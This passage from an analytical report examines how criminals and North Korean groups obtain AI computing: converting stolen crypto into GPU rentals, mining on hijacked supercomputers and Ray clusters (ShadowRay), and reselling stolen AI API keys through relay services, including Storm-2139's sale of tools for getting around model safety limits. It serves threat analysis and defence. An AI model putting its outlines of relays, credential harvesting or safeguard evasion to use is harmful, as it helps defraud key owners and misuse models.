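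North Korean groups certainly rent ordinary servers, and APT43 appears to have bought mining power through hash rental. Renting AI hardware would not be very different. The evidence that they do so is weak, perhaps partly because nobody has a reason to investigate a well-disguised customer who pays the bill.

### What the stolen billions could rent

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also blamed for the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The analysis companies TRM Labs and Chainalysis had reached the same conclusion within a day of the Binance theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

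HeadTopics' *바이낸스 해킹 주범 북한, AI 해킹 기술 '정착' 단계 진입* reports that Choson Sinbo, a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan, objected that the FBI had not explained how it identified the people who control the wallets. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but it has a point about the published evidence. The attribution is still fairly strong because several investigators using different tools named the same group, though an outsider can't check it.

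As in the 2025 cloud intrusion by UNC4899, Google's name for what seems to be the same group, the hackers in this break-in got into a company's computing environment and took the coins. Binance first said that the attacker may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach a service container, a packaged program running on the company's servers, and later found further breaches.

Binance's partners and the authorities froze about $2.8 billion of the stolen money, leaving a little under $3.6 billion, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* reports that a court later authorised the seizure or restraint of part of the frozen money. That doesn't reduce the $3.6 billion any further, but more freezes could.

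The conversion into computing is simple:

GPU-hours = stolen money × share that survives laundering ÷ price per GPU-hour

Rental prices vary by chip, contract and seller. This estimate assumes $2.50 an hour for an H100, slightly below the $3 used earlier for the 2025 intrusion. If the thieves could spend all $3.6 billion at that price, they would get 1.44 billion GPU-hours, or about 164,000 GPUs running for a year. At $3 an hour, they would get 1.2 billion GPU-hours. The other rows in the table assume that the thieves lose part of the money and pay double to a seller who asks few questions. The shares lost are guesses, chosen to show how quickly the total falls.

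| Share of the $3.6 billion spent on GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | GPUs running for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | $2.50 | 1.44 billion | 164,000 |
| Half | $5 | 360 million | 41,000 |
| A tenth | $5 | 72 million | 8,200 |
| A hundredth | $5 | 7.2 million | 820 |

Even the amount in the last row is far more AI computing than anyone has publicly shown North Korea to have. But buying GPUs with cryptocurrency is much harder than dividing its value by the price of a GPU suggests.

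The first obstacle is laundering. The FBI listed 628 cryptocurrency addresses connected to the theft and urged companies to block transactions with them. The thieves have converted most of the stolen funds into Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and are moving it through exchanges, mixers and bridges, which transfer value from one blockchain to another. Each step costs a fee and gives someone another chance to freeze the money. The analysis company Elliptic found that the laundering was automated, so the number of transfers is not much of a burden. It is harder to find someone who will exchange billions in suspicious coins for money that a cloud company will accept.

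Renting makes this easier in one way, because the customer doesn't pay for everything upfront. A group would need to launder about $3 million a month to rent 820 GPUs at $5 an hour each, or about $300 million a month to rent 164,000 at $2.50.

No reputable cloud company would knowingly rent to North Korea, so it would have to use a front company or a false identity to pass the seller's checks. North Koreans are good at using false identities. They have obtained remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, sometimes with "laptop farms", rooms of computers in the United States that make the workers appear to live there. A false identity that satisfies a recruiter would probably also be enough to open a small cloud account, but a customer who wants a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year can expect lawyers and bankers to ask who owns the company and where its money comes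 from.

A new, unknown company that rented tens of thousands of AI chips would also stand out under the cloud monitoring that Heim and colleagues propose. North Korea could split the order among many accounts to avoid notice. Five hundred accounts with eight H100s each would provide 4,000 GPUs, and each account would cost $14,400 a month, an ordinary bill for a small AI company. This works for inference, because each group of eight GPUs can run its own copy of a model, but it works badly for training one large model, because the machines might be spread over dozens of data centres.

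Buying the chips would avoid a cloud company's monitoring, but North Korea would have to smuggle them in or find a friendly host abroad. At $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, $3.6 billion would buy 12,000 servers, or 96,000 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings or networks. The servers would also need around 150 megawatts of electricity, and North Korea is already short of energy. The chips that INSS found in North Korean papers were probably smuggled in, but a few old graphics cards are much easier to smuggle than thousands of servers.

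Not all of the money North Korea steals is available for computing. The Straits Times cites a 2024 estimate by UN experts that cyber theft and other illicit finance could be paying for about 40% of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A former US official told the paper that the money now seems to be enough for naval vessels and drones as well. To spend it on GPUs instead, Kim Jong Un would have to put them ahead of these military programmes.

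### Does a rich thief need to hijack computing?

North Korea may have little reason to steal GPU-hours if it can steal $3.6 billion in twenty minutes, because renting enough chips to run AI models for its hackers would cost very little by comparison. INSS puts the country's cyber force at about 8,400 people. If each of them used a million tokens a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters, which is heavy use, the total would be 8.4 billion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP a day. At 30% of their rated speed, 65 H100s could do this, and renting them would cost about $1.4 million a year. At 3%, the force would need 650 H100s, at $14 million a year. Either cost is less than half a percent of the unfrozen Binance money.

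The obstacles to buying are also low at this scale. Sixty-five GPUs could be spread across eight or nine small accounts. The regime would need only a few false identities and a way to pay, not a front company with a plausible history.

Unlike buying or renting, hijacking machines involves no seller, so nobody checks the group's identity, investigators have no payment to trace and nothing has to be delivered. The records also lead to the victim. This matters most for a group that wants to run an open-weight model without any provider knowing and can't risk questions from a cloud company. It would matter more if customer checks became stricter, because renting would become harder but hijacking would not.

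A second reply is that the stolen money may not reach the hackers who would need it. TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that stole the coins, may have only a dozen or so members, according to experts cited by The Straits Times, and there is no sign that they share the proceeds with spies in other units. Groups that have to cover their own running costs, as APT43 and Andariel seem to, may be short of cash even though the regime is rich, and a hijacked GPU server would save them $14,400 a month. But they also have other ways to raise that money, and they wouldn't lose a rented server when a victim's administrator noticed the electricity bill.

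Stealing computing therefore looks like a convenience for North Korea, most useful for small, secret or badly funded operations. It is a poor way to get thousands of GPUs in one place for months, which is also hard to do with money. A hijacker would need a victim who owns such a cluster and doesn't notice that someone else is using it.

None of the findings from Genians, INSS, Microsoft or the FBI described above shows a North Korean group running an AI model on a hijacked machine. This is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened, because none of these investigators was specifically looking for it, and a small model on a hijacked server is easy to mistake for other unwanted software. Google suspects UNC6508 of running a model this way, but links that group to China.

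Kimsuky's local tools come closest to a North Korean example of AI models running on stolen computing resources. If one of the servers that held them belonged to a company Kimsuky had broken into, Genians has already published the first known example without identifying it as one. The hosting company's records would probably settle this by showing who was paying for the server.

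## Criminal mining on cloud accounts, supercomputers and AI clusters

Criminals outside North Korea have mined on far better hardware than the servers in the North Korean record. Between 2020 and 2025 they got into research supercomputers, large cloud accounts and clusters on which companies train AI models. The hardware became much more valuable, but the income from mining did not rise to match, because of the way mining pays:

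Income per day = share of the network's computing power × coins issued per day × price of a coin

A currency such as Monero issues about the same number of coins each day however many machines are mining it, so thieves who add machines take a bigger share of a fixed amount. In May 2020 the world's Monero miners together earned roughly $80,000 a day, which was the most that thieves could have earned by mining it.

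### The supercomputer break-ins of 2020

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh shut users out of ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer, because someone had broken in. By the end of that week about a dozen supercomputers in Germany, Britain and Switzerland were offline, according to The Cyber Post, and a journalist at *Der Spiegel* counted at least nine in Germany alone. The earliest attack he reported was on 9 January.

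A supercomputer consists of many ordinary computers joined by very fast links. *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the sizes and costs of several that went offline. Balena, at the University of Bath, where Davenport led the response, had 3,000 processor cores and cost £1.2 million. ARCHER had 120,000 cores and cost £43 million, and SuperMUC in Munich had 300,000 and cost £90 million.

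The intruders used stolen logins. Researchers often have accounts on several supercomputers and move between them with key files instead of passwords, so someone who gets into one machine may find what they need to get into the next. Davenport told his university at the time that there was strong evidence that the attack was in Germany before it reached Britain, probably through ARCHER.

The evidence for mining comes from the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research data centres. In mid-May it described two incidents, possibly related, in which attackers used stolen credentials to mine Monero on the processors of academic data centres. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers logged in through three networks they had already broken into, one at a university in Kraków and two in China. In one incident the miner ran for only part of each day,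 which would have reduced its earnings.

Several victims disputed press reports that the whole wave of break-ins was a mining campaign. Edinburgh said that reports of mining on ARCHER were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Dieter Kranzlmüller, the director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), which runs SuperMUC, called mining an unproven hypothesis. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), he also said that there was no evidence that the attacks came from China, and that his staff would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. The argument about power is weaker for a machine that is already busy, because a miner there would mostly slow down the researchers' own jobs, though the researchers would probably have complained.

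Davenport and others suspected that the mining was cover for something else. Davenport adds that people without access to secret information still don't know how the intruders gained full control of the machines. EGI (2020) was cautious, writing on 20 May that attackers had installed mining malware "in some instances". The safest conclusion is that somebody mined on some academic machines that spring, and that the motive for breaking into the largest ones is unknown.

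In another unexplained case, the security company ESET (2021) found unusually sophisticated malware called Kobalos on large research clusters and at an Asian internet provider. Kobalos gave the attackers general control of a machine, but nobody could connect it to mining or work out what they wanted.

Mining would have been a poor use of these machines. If intruders had taken over all of ARCHER and each core had made 250 attempts per second at Monero's calculation, the total would have been 30 million attempts per second, or about 2% of the network's total at the time. This would have earned a little under $2,000 a day. ARCHER's purchase price, spread over seven years, comes to about $21,000 a day, so even without counting electricity or staff, the owner would have spent more than ten dollars for every dollar the thieves earned.

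The disruption also cost more than the mining could have earned. Bath took Balena offline from 13 May to 22 May. In Munich, SuperMUC kept running jobs, but on 1 June users still couldn't log in to collect their results.

### What cloud mining costs and earns

In the clearest court case, the miner opened the cloud accounts himself rather than hijacking someone else's. US prosecutors said that Charles O. Parks III, of Nebraska, opened accounts with two cloud companies in 2021 under various personal and company names. He persuaded the companies to give him more computing power and let him pay later, mined Ether, Litecoin and Monero worth nearly $1 million, and left more than $3.5 million in unpaid bills. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

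Parks did not pay, so the cloud companies bore the loss. Stricter checks on new customers might have stopped him, but they probably would not have stopped a man Ukrainian police arrested in January 2024, because he reportedly used existing customers' accounts. The police and Europol say he broke into about 1,500 of them, used them to create more than a million virtual machines, and mined over $2 million in cryptocurrency, or about $1,300 per account.

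Parks cost the cloud companies roughly $3.50 for each dollar he mined. In 2022, the security company Sysdig estimated that a gang called TeamTNT had cost its victims $53 for each dollar it mined, running up about $430,000 in cloud bills to mine $8,100 in Monero.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each of them mined, and when. Parks mined during the 2021 cryptocurrency boom, when GPUs could still earn good money from Ether, while TeamTNT mined Monero on ordinary cloud processors. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which ended the most profitable use of stolen GPUs. Both ratios also count cloud computing at the customer's price, which includes the cloud company's profit. Sysdig sells cloud security and benefits from an alarming estimate, but its figure is roughly in line with the ARCHER calculation, which leaves out electricity, staff and profit.

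### Ray and its missing login

Ray is open-source software that runs one program across many machines. It divides the program into tasks, sends each task to a machine with a free processor or GPU, and collects the results. Developers use it to train and run models that are too big for one machine. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says Ray's users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI.

A group of machines running Ray is called a cluster, and each machine is a node. The cluster has a control page, the dashboard, which also accepts new jobs, and a job can be any program. For years Ray had no login for submitting jobs, so anybody who could reach the dashboard over a network could use the whole cluster.

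In late 2023 security researchers published five flaws in Ray, including the missing login. Anyscale fixed the other four but denied that this one was a flaw. *Update on Ray CVEs* (Anyscale, 2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can submit a job therefore already has permission to run code, and the network around the cluster has to keep strangers out. Anyscale also worried that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect network security, but it promised to add one as a second line of defence.

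Oligo Security, the company that discovered the attacks on Ray, replied that many users never build the barrier. Some standard installation instructions for Ray made the dashboard accept connections from any network, and AI specialists often lack security expertise. The public catalogue of software flaws also marked this flaw as "disputed", so many automatic scanners ignored it. Oligo therefore called it a "shadow vulnerability" and named the attacks ShadowRay.

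The attacks of the following two years supported Oligo's view of what happens in practice when thousands of busy teams install the software, though Anyscale is right that a login would add little to a cluster that strangers cannot reach. Anyscale has moved some way towards Oligo's position. In 2024 it released a free tool for finding exposed clusters, which it described as misconfigured, and in late 2025 it added an optional login in Ray version 2.52.0.

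On 26 November 2025, the security company VulnCheck registered a new flaw because the login in Anyscale's software was off by default. The CVE catalogue's administrators withdrew the entry within a week because it conflicted with Anyscale's stated security model and with the existing entry. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the withdrawn entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Anyscale plans to turn the login on by default in a later version. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still listed the original flaw as disputed in October 2026.

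### The two ShadowRay campaigns

The first campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024, when Oligo published its findings. The oldest trace Oligo found on a hijacked cluster dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. The victims included universities and medical and video-analysis companies. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used reference on hacking methods, gives the same dates but takes them from Oligo, so it does not independently confirm them.

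Oligo found hundreds of hijacked clusters, most of them already running miners or remote-control programs. It estimated that the machines and computing power could be worth almost a billion dollars. This estimate should be treated with caution because Oligo did not publish the number of machines, and it cited Amazon cloud prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. That is $98 an hour, about the list price at the time for a server with eight H100 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price used earlier for the 2025 cloud intrusion, the same server would cost $210,000 a year.

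The thieves earned far less than a billion dollars. Monero's network issues about 158,000 coins a year, worth around $22 million in total at early 2024 prices. Oligo also traced one of the attackers' accounts to a mining pool for Zephyr, a minor currency. Miners in a pool combine their computing power and share the proceeds. The account ranked 148th of 3,216, which is low for anyone with a large fraction of a billion dollars' worth of machines. The attackers used several pools, so their total earnings were probably higher than this account's.

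In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, by a different group that called itself IronErn440. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that the group may have been active since September 2024 and had automated much of the work. Once inside a cluster, the group had Ray distribute the miner to every node like any other job. It also used hijacked clusters to search for more exposed ones, so the campaign spread by itself. When the code-sharing site GitHub blocked the group's account on 17 November, it opened a new one within two hours.

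Lumelsky and Elbaz found several criminal groups, including IronErn440, competing for the processors on these machines. IronErn440's scripts searched for rival miners, shut them down, and blocked connections to the pools that rivals used. The group also tried to lock out other intruders. It used hijacked clusters to overload other computers, and the researchers suspect that some of the targets were rivals' mining pools.

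This fight also harmed the owners. The scripts shut down programs that used a lot of processor time, except the group's own miner. A training run that had been going for days could look much like a rival's miner and be shut down too. For the thieves, the competition made a hijacked cluster unreliable, because another gang could take it over at any time.

### What the intruders took besides computing

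A cluster that trains models needs access to the training data, the finished weights and often several outside services. It therefore holds the passwords and keys for all of them. On hijacked clusters in the first campaign, Oligo found:

- passwords for companies' live databases
- keys that opened other machines in the same cloud account
- access tokens for OpenAI accounts, which a thief could use to run models at the owner's expense
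- tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that would have let a thief replace a company's models with altered ones
- tokens for the payment service Stripe and the messaging service Slack

Finding a key on a hijacked machine does not prove that the intruder copied it. The job histories showed that attackers had taken files of scrambled passwords, and Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the intruders in the second campaign copied database passwords. They write only that attackers "could steal" model weights, source code and user data. However, Wiz, another security company, lists models and datasets among the things the group took in its summary of the campaign.

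One server in the second campaign gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe it as everything one company had been doing for several years. They also write that it would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because even one petabyte would require a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to one.

The archive could still have been worth more than any mining on that company's machines. Mining income stops when the owner shuts down the miner, but a thief who has copied the weights can run the model elsewhere for as long as it is useful. An OpenAI token also keeps working until somebody cancels it, even after the owner has cleaned the cluster.

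### How many machines

Press reports on ShadowRay mix several counts of different things. The largest is Lumelsky and Elbaz's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone could reach over the internet in November 2025. Some of these were decoys that researchers had set up to catch intruders. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already hijacked, and they give no total for the second campaign.

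The summary of Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* says the attackers infected more than 5,000 nodes, but its main text says only that more than 5,000 were reachable. The article also says an old version of Ray fixed the flaw, which contradicts both Oligo and Anyscale, so its numbers deserve little trust.

Even the first campaign's figures are hard to reconcile. Oligo reported thousands of hijacked servers, but in March 2024, two days after Oligo's report, the internet-scanning company Censys found only 315 exposed Ray hosts worldwide (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). Both figures could be right, because a scan detects the dashboard but not the machines behind it, and 315 dashboards with ten nodes each would mean over 3,000 machines. Different scanning methods, or owners who closed their clusters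 after the news, could also explain part of the gap.

| Number | What it counts | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 315 | Ray hosts reachable from the internet, March 2024 | Censys |
| Hundreds | Hijacked clusters, first campaign | Oligo Security |
| Thousands | Hijacked servers, first campaign | Oligo Security |
| Over 230,000 | Ray servers reachable from the internet, November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
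| Over 1,000 | Nodes in the largest hijacked cluster described | Lumelsky and Elbaz |

The last row best shows what thieves can get in one place. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimated that renting such a cluster costs $3 million to $4 million a year, and they found miners using the processors at full speed on more than half of the cluster.

Renting a thousand AI servers would cost far more than $3 million to $4 million a year. Divided among a thousand nodes, that is about 34 to 46 cents an hour each, the price of a modest machine with no powerful GPU. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of one Nvidia A100, an AI GPU a generation older than the H100, at $3 to $4 an hour. If the entire rental value had been in A100s, the cluster would have contained between 85 and 150 of them. The real number was probably much smaller. The group took over clusters with A100s, but the report does not give the number of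 GPUs in the largest of those.

### The flaw of 2026

Attackers have since found a second way into Ray. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a newer flaw in Ray to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it or stop using the software. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA published no details of the attacks, so it is not known whether the intruders wanted computing power, data or something else. CISA listed the flaw's use in ransomware as unknown.

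The older flaw affects clusters that strangers can reach, while the newer one also puts developers who use Ray on their own computers at risk, because attackers can reach it through Firefox or Safari, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025). This somewhat undermines Anyscale's original argument, since keeping outsiders off the network does not help if a trusted person's browser can carry the attack inside.

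Nobody disputes that this one is a flaw. Anyscale fixed it nearly nine months before CISA's warning, in version 2.52.0, which also introduced the optional login. A developer's own computer is worth little to a miner, but it may hold credentials for a large cluster.

### Why mine coins on AI hardware?

An A100 that rents for $3.50 an hour costs $84 a day. Suppose it can mine coins worth $1 a day, which is probably generous now that Ethereum no longer uses mining. A thief who rented it out all day at a tenth of the normal price would make $8.40, and even three hours of rental would earn more than a day of mining. This comparison doesn't explain why both ShadowRay groups mined.

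Part of the answer is that the attackers could also earn coins from ordinary processors. Both campaigns did mine on GPUs, and IronErn440 specifically looked for clusters with A100s. But Monero and Zephyr are better suited to ordinary processors, which AI clusters also have in large numbers and often leave partly idle while the GPUs run. IronErn440's scripts labelled any machine with at least eight processor cores and full administrator access a "VERY GOOD BOY". On a machine the group already controlled, even a dollar a day from each GPU was extra income for almost no extra work.

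Mining is also far less trouble than renting out stolen machines. A mining pool accepts work from anyone, requires no explanation of where the machines came from, and pays automatically. If an owner or a rival gang shuts down the miner after six hours, the thief keeps six hours' worth of coins, whereas a customer renting a GPU to train a model would lose unsaved work and want a refund. The thief would also have to find customers, collect payment, set up a suitable machine for each, and deal with complaints. A gang that takes over hundreds of clusters of different kinds can run the same miner on all of them, which makes a low income per machine acceptable.

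Selling an AI model's answers avoids some of these problems, because each request takes seconds and the seller can switch to another machine when one disappears. Google's researchers saw one group charging $60 a month for stolen access. At that price, one subscriber brings in $2 a day, twice the assumed income from mining on an A100. One A100 could serve several dozen light users of a medium-sized open-weight model, and thirty of them would together pay $60 a day.

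The weak point in this calculation is demand. Customers who will pay for illicit AI access mostly want the best hosted models, whose weights are not on the hijacked cluster. A thief can sell access to those models with a stolen API key and no GPUs. The OpenAI tokens in a cluster's files may therefore be worth more than its A100 GPUs to a gang that wants to resell AI access.

So resale probably pays better per machine, at least for a thief who already has customers. It is much less clear whether it pays better per hour of the thief's effort, and Oligo's reports give the attackers' pool rankings but not their income. A gang can also combine the two by mining on the CPUs and selling the tokens to a specialist, while leaving the GPUs alone because their owner is more likely to notice if they slow down.

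## Stolen access to commercial AI models

Criminals were already reselling stolen AI access in 2024. In 2026, Mandiant worked on several such cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million in total at some organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Most press accounts of these cases go back to one document, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google and Mandiant published on 2 November. The accounts therefore don't independently confirm one another, and some exaggerate what the document says. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but the passage it quotes from Google says only that one group "quickly" ran up more than $100,000. Google sees a lot of this activity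 because it runs a cloud and sells AI models, but it also sells Mandiant's help to the victims.

### Suppliers, relays and subscribers

Some suppliers get working credentials by automatically searching public code, phone apps and websites, where many developers leave API keys by mistake. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for forgotten keys and passwords, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Other suppliers use malware to take keys from developers' computers.

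A cloud login with wide permissions is more useful to a thief than a key to a single service, because it may let the thief create new keys, switch on more models and remove spending limits. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that brokers sell developers' accounts of this kind. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders switched on AI services that had been off, according to Help Net Security. A company that doesn't use AI can therefore still get a huge bill for it.

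The resellers run relays, which Google calls "LLM Mixers" and Unit 42 calls "transfer stations". Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures à un million* and Unit 42 describe how they work. In outline:

1. A subscriber pays the relay a monthly fee or buys credits.
2. The subscriber's requests go to the relay instead of the AI company.
3. The relay forwards each request with a key from its stolen pool.
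4. The AI company receives a valid key, runs the model and charges the key's owner.
5. The relay passes the answer back to the subscriber and keeps count of the usage.

Many relays run on the same few open-source programs, which already handle billing and the pool of keys, so a reseller doesn't have to write much software.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) mentions people banned by AI companies and customers in sanctioned countries among the subscribers to stolen access. According to Unit 42, many subscribers are developers who simply want cheap access, and it found advertisements on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Some buyers may want the models' answers to train rival models, and others want help breaking into computer systems.

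Buyers of resold access can't be sure what they are getting. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers, so customers could end up paying for other people's use of Claude.

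### From one break-in to a market

Sysdig published the first documented case in May 2024. Thieves had stolen cloud credentials from a company's system, checked which AI models the account could use, and tried to run them. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, with the thieves using as much as the account's limits allowed. Nobody had received a bill for that amount. By September 2024, as more advanced models came out, Sysdig had raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day. Two years later, Mandiant found charges of that size on actual bills.

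In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that the members collected customers' exposed credentials, used them to reach the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts, and sold access along with tools for getting around the models' safety limits. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the network consisted of creators, who made the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

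Storm-2139 therefore sold a way to get forbidden images, which an ordinary discount account does not offer. Customers who wanted such images might pay more than the official price.

The next well-documented market mainly sold access at a discount. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Pillar Security observed between December 2025 and January 2026. One part of the operation scanned the internet for AI services without a login, a second tested whether they worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold access. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, silver.inc offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Some targets were models on their owners' own servers, so this market sold both hijacked machines and access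 to hosted models.

Pillar counted 35,000 attack sessions, all against decoys it had set up itself. The count reflects how active the scanners were, but it is little help in estimating how many real companies lost money. The sessions may not all belong to one campaign, because by the end of January 60% of the attack traffic came from what Pillar considered a separate group with other aims.

Pillar traced the marketplace to someone using the alias "Hecker", partly because the site's control panel displayed that name to visitors. Cohen and Fogel call Bizarre Bazaar the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace. Whether it was the first depends on the definitions of those terms, since Microsoft had accused named people of selling stolen access almost a year earlier.

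### Discounts and rising prices

Jet Night, the service that Google's researchers studied, claims to offer unlimited use of the most advanced models for $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250 a month, so the discount is 40% to 76%. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that other sellers offer discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At that discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account.

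Google concluded from the price gap that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence, because a reseller could also charge low prices by sharing one flat-rate subscription among several customers or secretly giving them a cheaper model. Google also traced stolen keys to the service, which is stronger evidence. Jet Night also announced several outages to its customers, which Google thinks happened when victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys.

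Prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled on average in 2026, according to Google figures in @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. The numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply, and since prices still went up, demand probably grew faster than supply.

The average could also have risen because sellers were offering better accounts. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google's threat intelligence group, said that personal AI accounts sell for little on criminal forums while company accounts are valuable, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). A company account often has much higher limits, and the provider bills for extra usage instead of stopping the service. If company accounts made up a larger share of sales, the average would rise even if no kind of account became more expensive.

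### How much AI work a million dollars buys

The thief who made 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left a bill of nearly $1 million was supplying keys to Jet Night. AI companies normally charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes:

Bill = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The victim's models and prices are not public, so the conversion here uses Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. When Anthropic released the model in November 2025, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 3 cents.

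The mix of input and output tokens makes a large difference to how much a million dollars buys. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, usually has to reread the record of its earlier steps at each new one, so it uses far more input than output. If it used ten input tokens for each output token, a million output tokens would cost $25 and the ten million input tokens $50. A million dollars would buy about 13,300 of these $75 bundles.

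The table shows this mix and the two extremes. The last column assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and H100s running at 30% of their rated speed, as in the earlier estimate for North Korea's cyber force.

| What $1 million bought | Input tokens | Output tokens | H100-hours to do the same work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output only | None | 40 billion | 7,400 |
| Ten input tokens per output token | 133 billion | 13 billion | 27,000 |
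| Input only | 200 billion | None | 37,000 |

In the middle row, the model would have written about 10 billion words, or 100,000 long books. The input and output together would be enough for all 8,400 members of North Korea's cyber force to use a million tokens each per day for 17 days.

The hours in the last column are much rougher than the token counts. AI companies don't publish the size of their best models, and chips usually run less efficiently when generating output than when processing input. Providers also reuse some of their work when a customer sends the same text again, and they charge less for it. Still, 27,000 H100-hours would cost about $81,000 at $3 an hour, so most of a million-dollar bill may be the price of access to a commercial model rather than the cost of running the chips.

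If the thief used all of it in eight hours, the work would have taken about 3,400 H100s. But this figure is questionable, because half a million calls for a million dollars is $2 per call, which in the middle row means 267,000 input tokens and 27,000 output tokens each time. That is a lot even for an agent. Unit 42 estimates that relays can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which suggests closer to one cent per call. At that rate, the 500,000 calls would have cost $5,000.

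Perhaps the thief used an expensive model or sent very long documents. The bill may also cover more than those eight hours. Infor.pl mentions the calls and the bill in separate sentences, and links the bill to Jet Night's use of the victim's account. The token totals don't depend on how long the theft lasted, but the figure of 3,400 GPUs does, so it is best treated as a maximum for this example.

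In a case from May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike found that a thief using a stolen cloud identity had sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before an automatic rate limit (throttling) slowed the traffic. That is about 1,700 requests a second, a hundred times the average rate in the Jet Night case. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, according to Business Standard (2026). This would make sense if they came from many customers of a relay.

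CrowdStrike did not report the final bill. If the service answered all 200,000 requests, the total would be $6,000 at 3 cents per request and $400,000 at $2. It probably did not answer them all, because a throttled service rejects requests. Request counts are therefore a poor measure of how much AI work was stolen.

Unit 42 also describes cases in which thieves connected exposed credentials to a relay within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. This resembles Google's case, and the two companies may have worked on the same victim, so adding up their figures would be a mistake.

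The victims' losses are also a bad measure of what the criminals earn. At $2 a day from each subscriber, a relay would need 50,000 subscribers to take in as much as a victim charged $100,000 a day would lose. If it had 5,000 subscribers, which is a guess, it would take in $10,000 a day, and the victim would lose $10 for every dollar the relay received. The equivalent loss from TeamTNT's mining was $53 per dollar.

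### Attackers who use the keys themselves

Some thieves use the stolen access to carry out further break-ins. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in UDN's *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起* that attackers want to use AI to gain an advantage of scale over defenders, and that tokens stolen from third parties help them do it. LB.ua argues that criminals get their AI cheaply, while the companies they attack must pay full price for the AI they use to defend themselves.

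Avoiding the price of one subscription matters little to a gang that extorts millions, but stolen access saves more when agents run day and night, because they can cost thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic lists three benefits for the thief: reselling the key, computing at the owner's expense, and hiding behind the owner's identity.

Anthropic's most detailed example involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The affiliates stole AI API keys while breaking into several organisations. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity company, and continuing an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also used the key to develop a shop for stolen payment cards.

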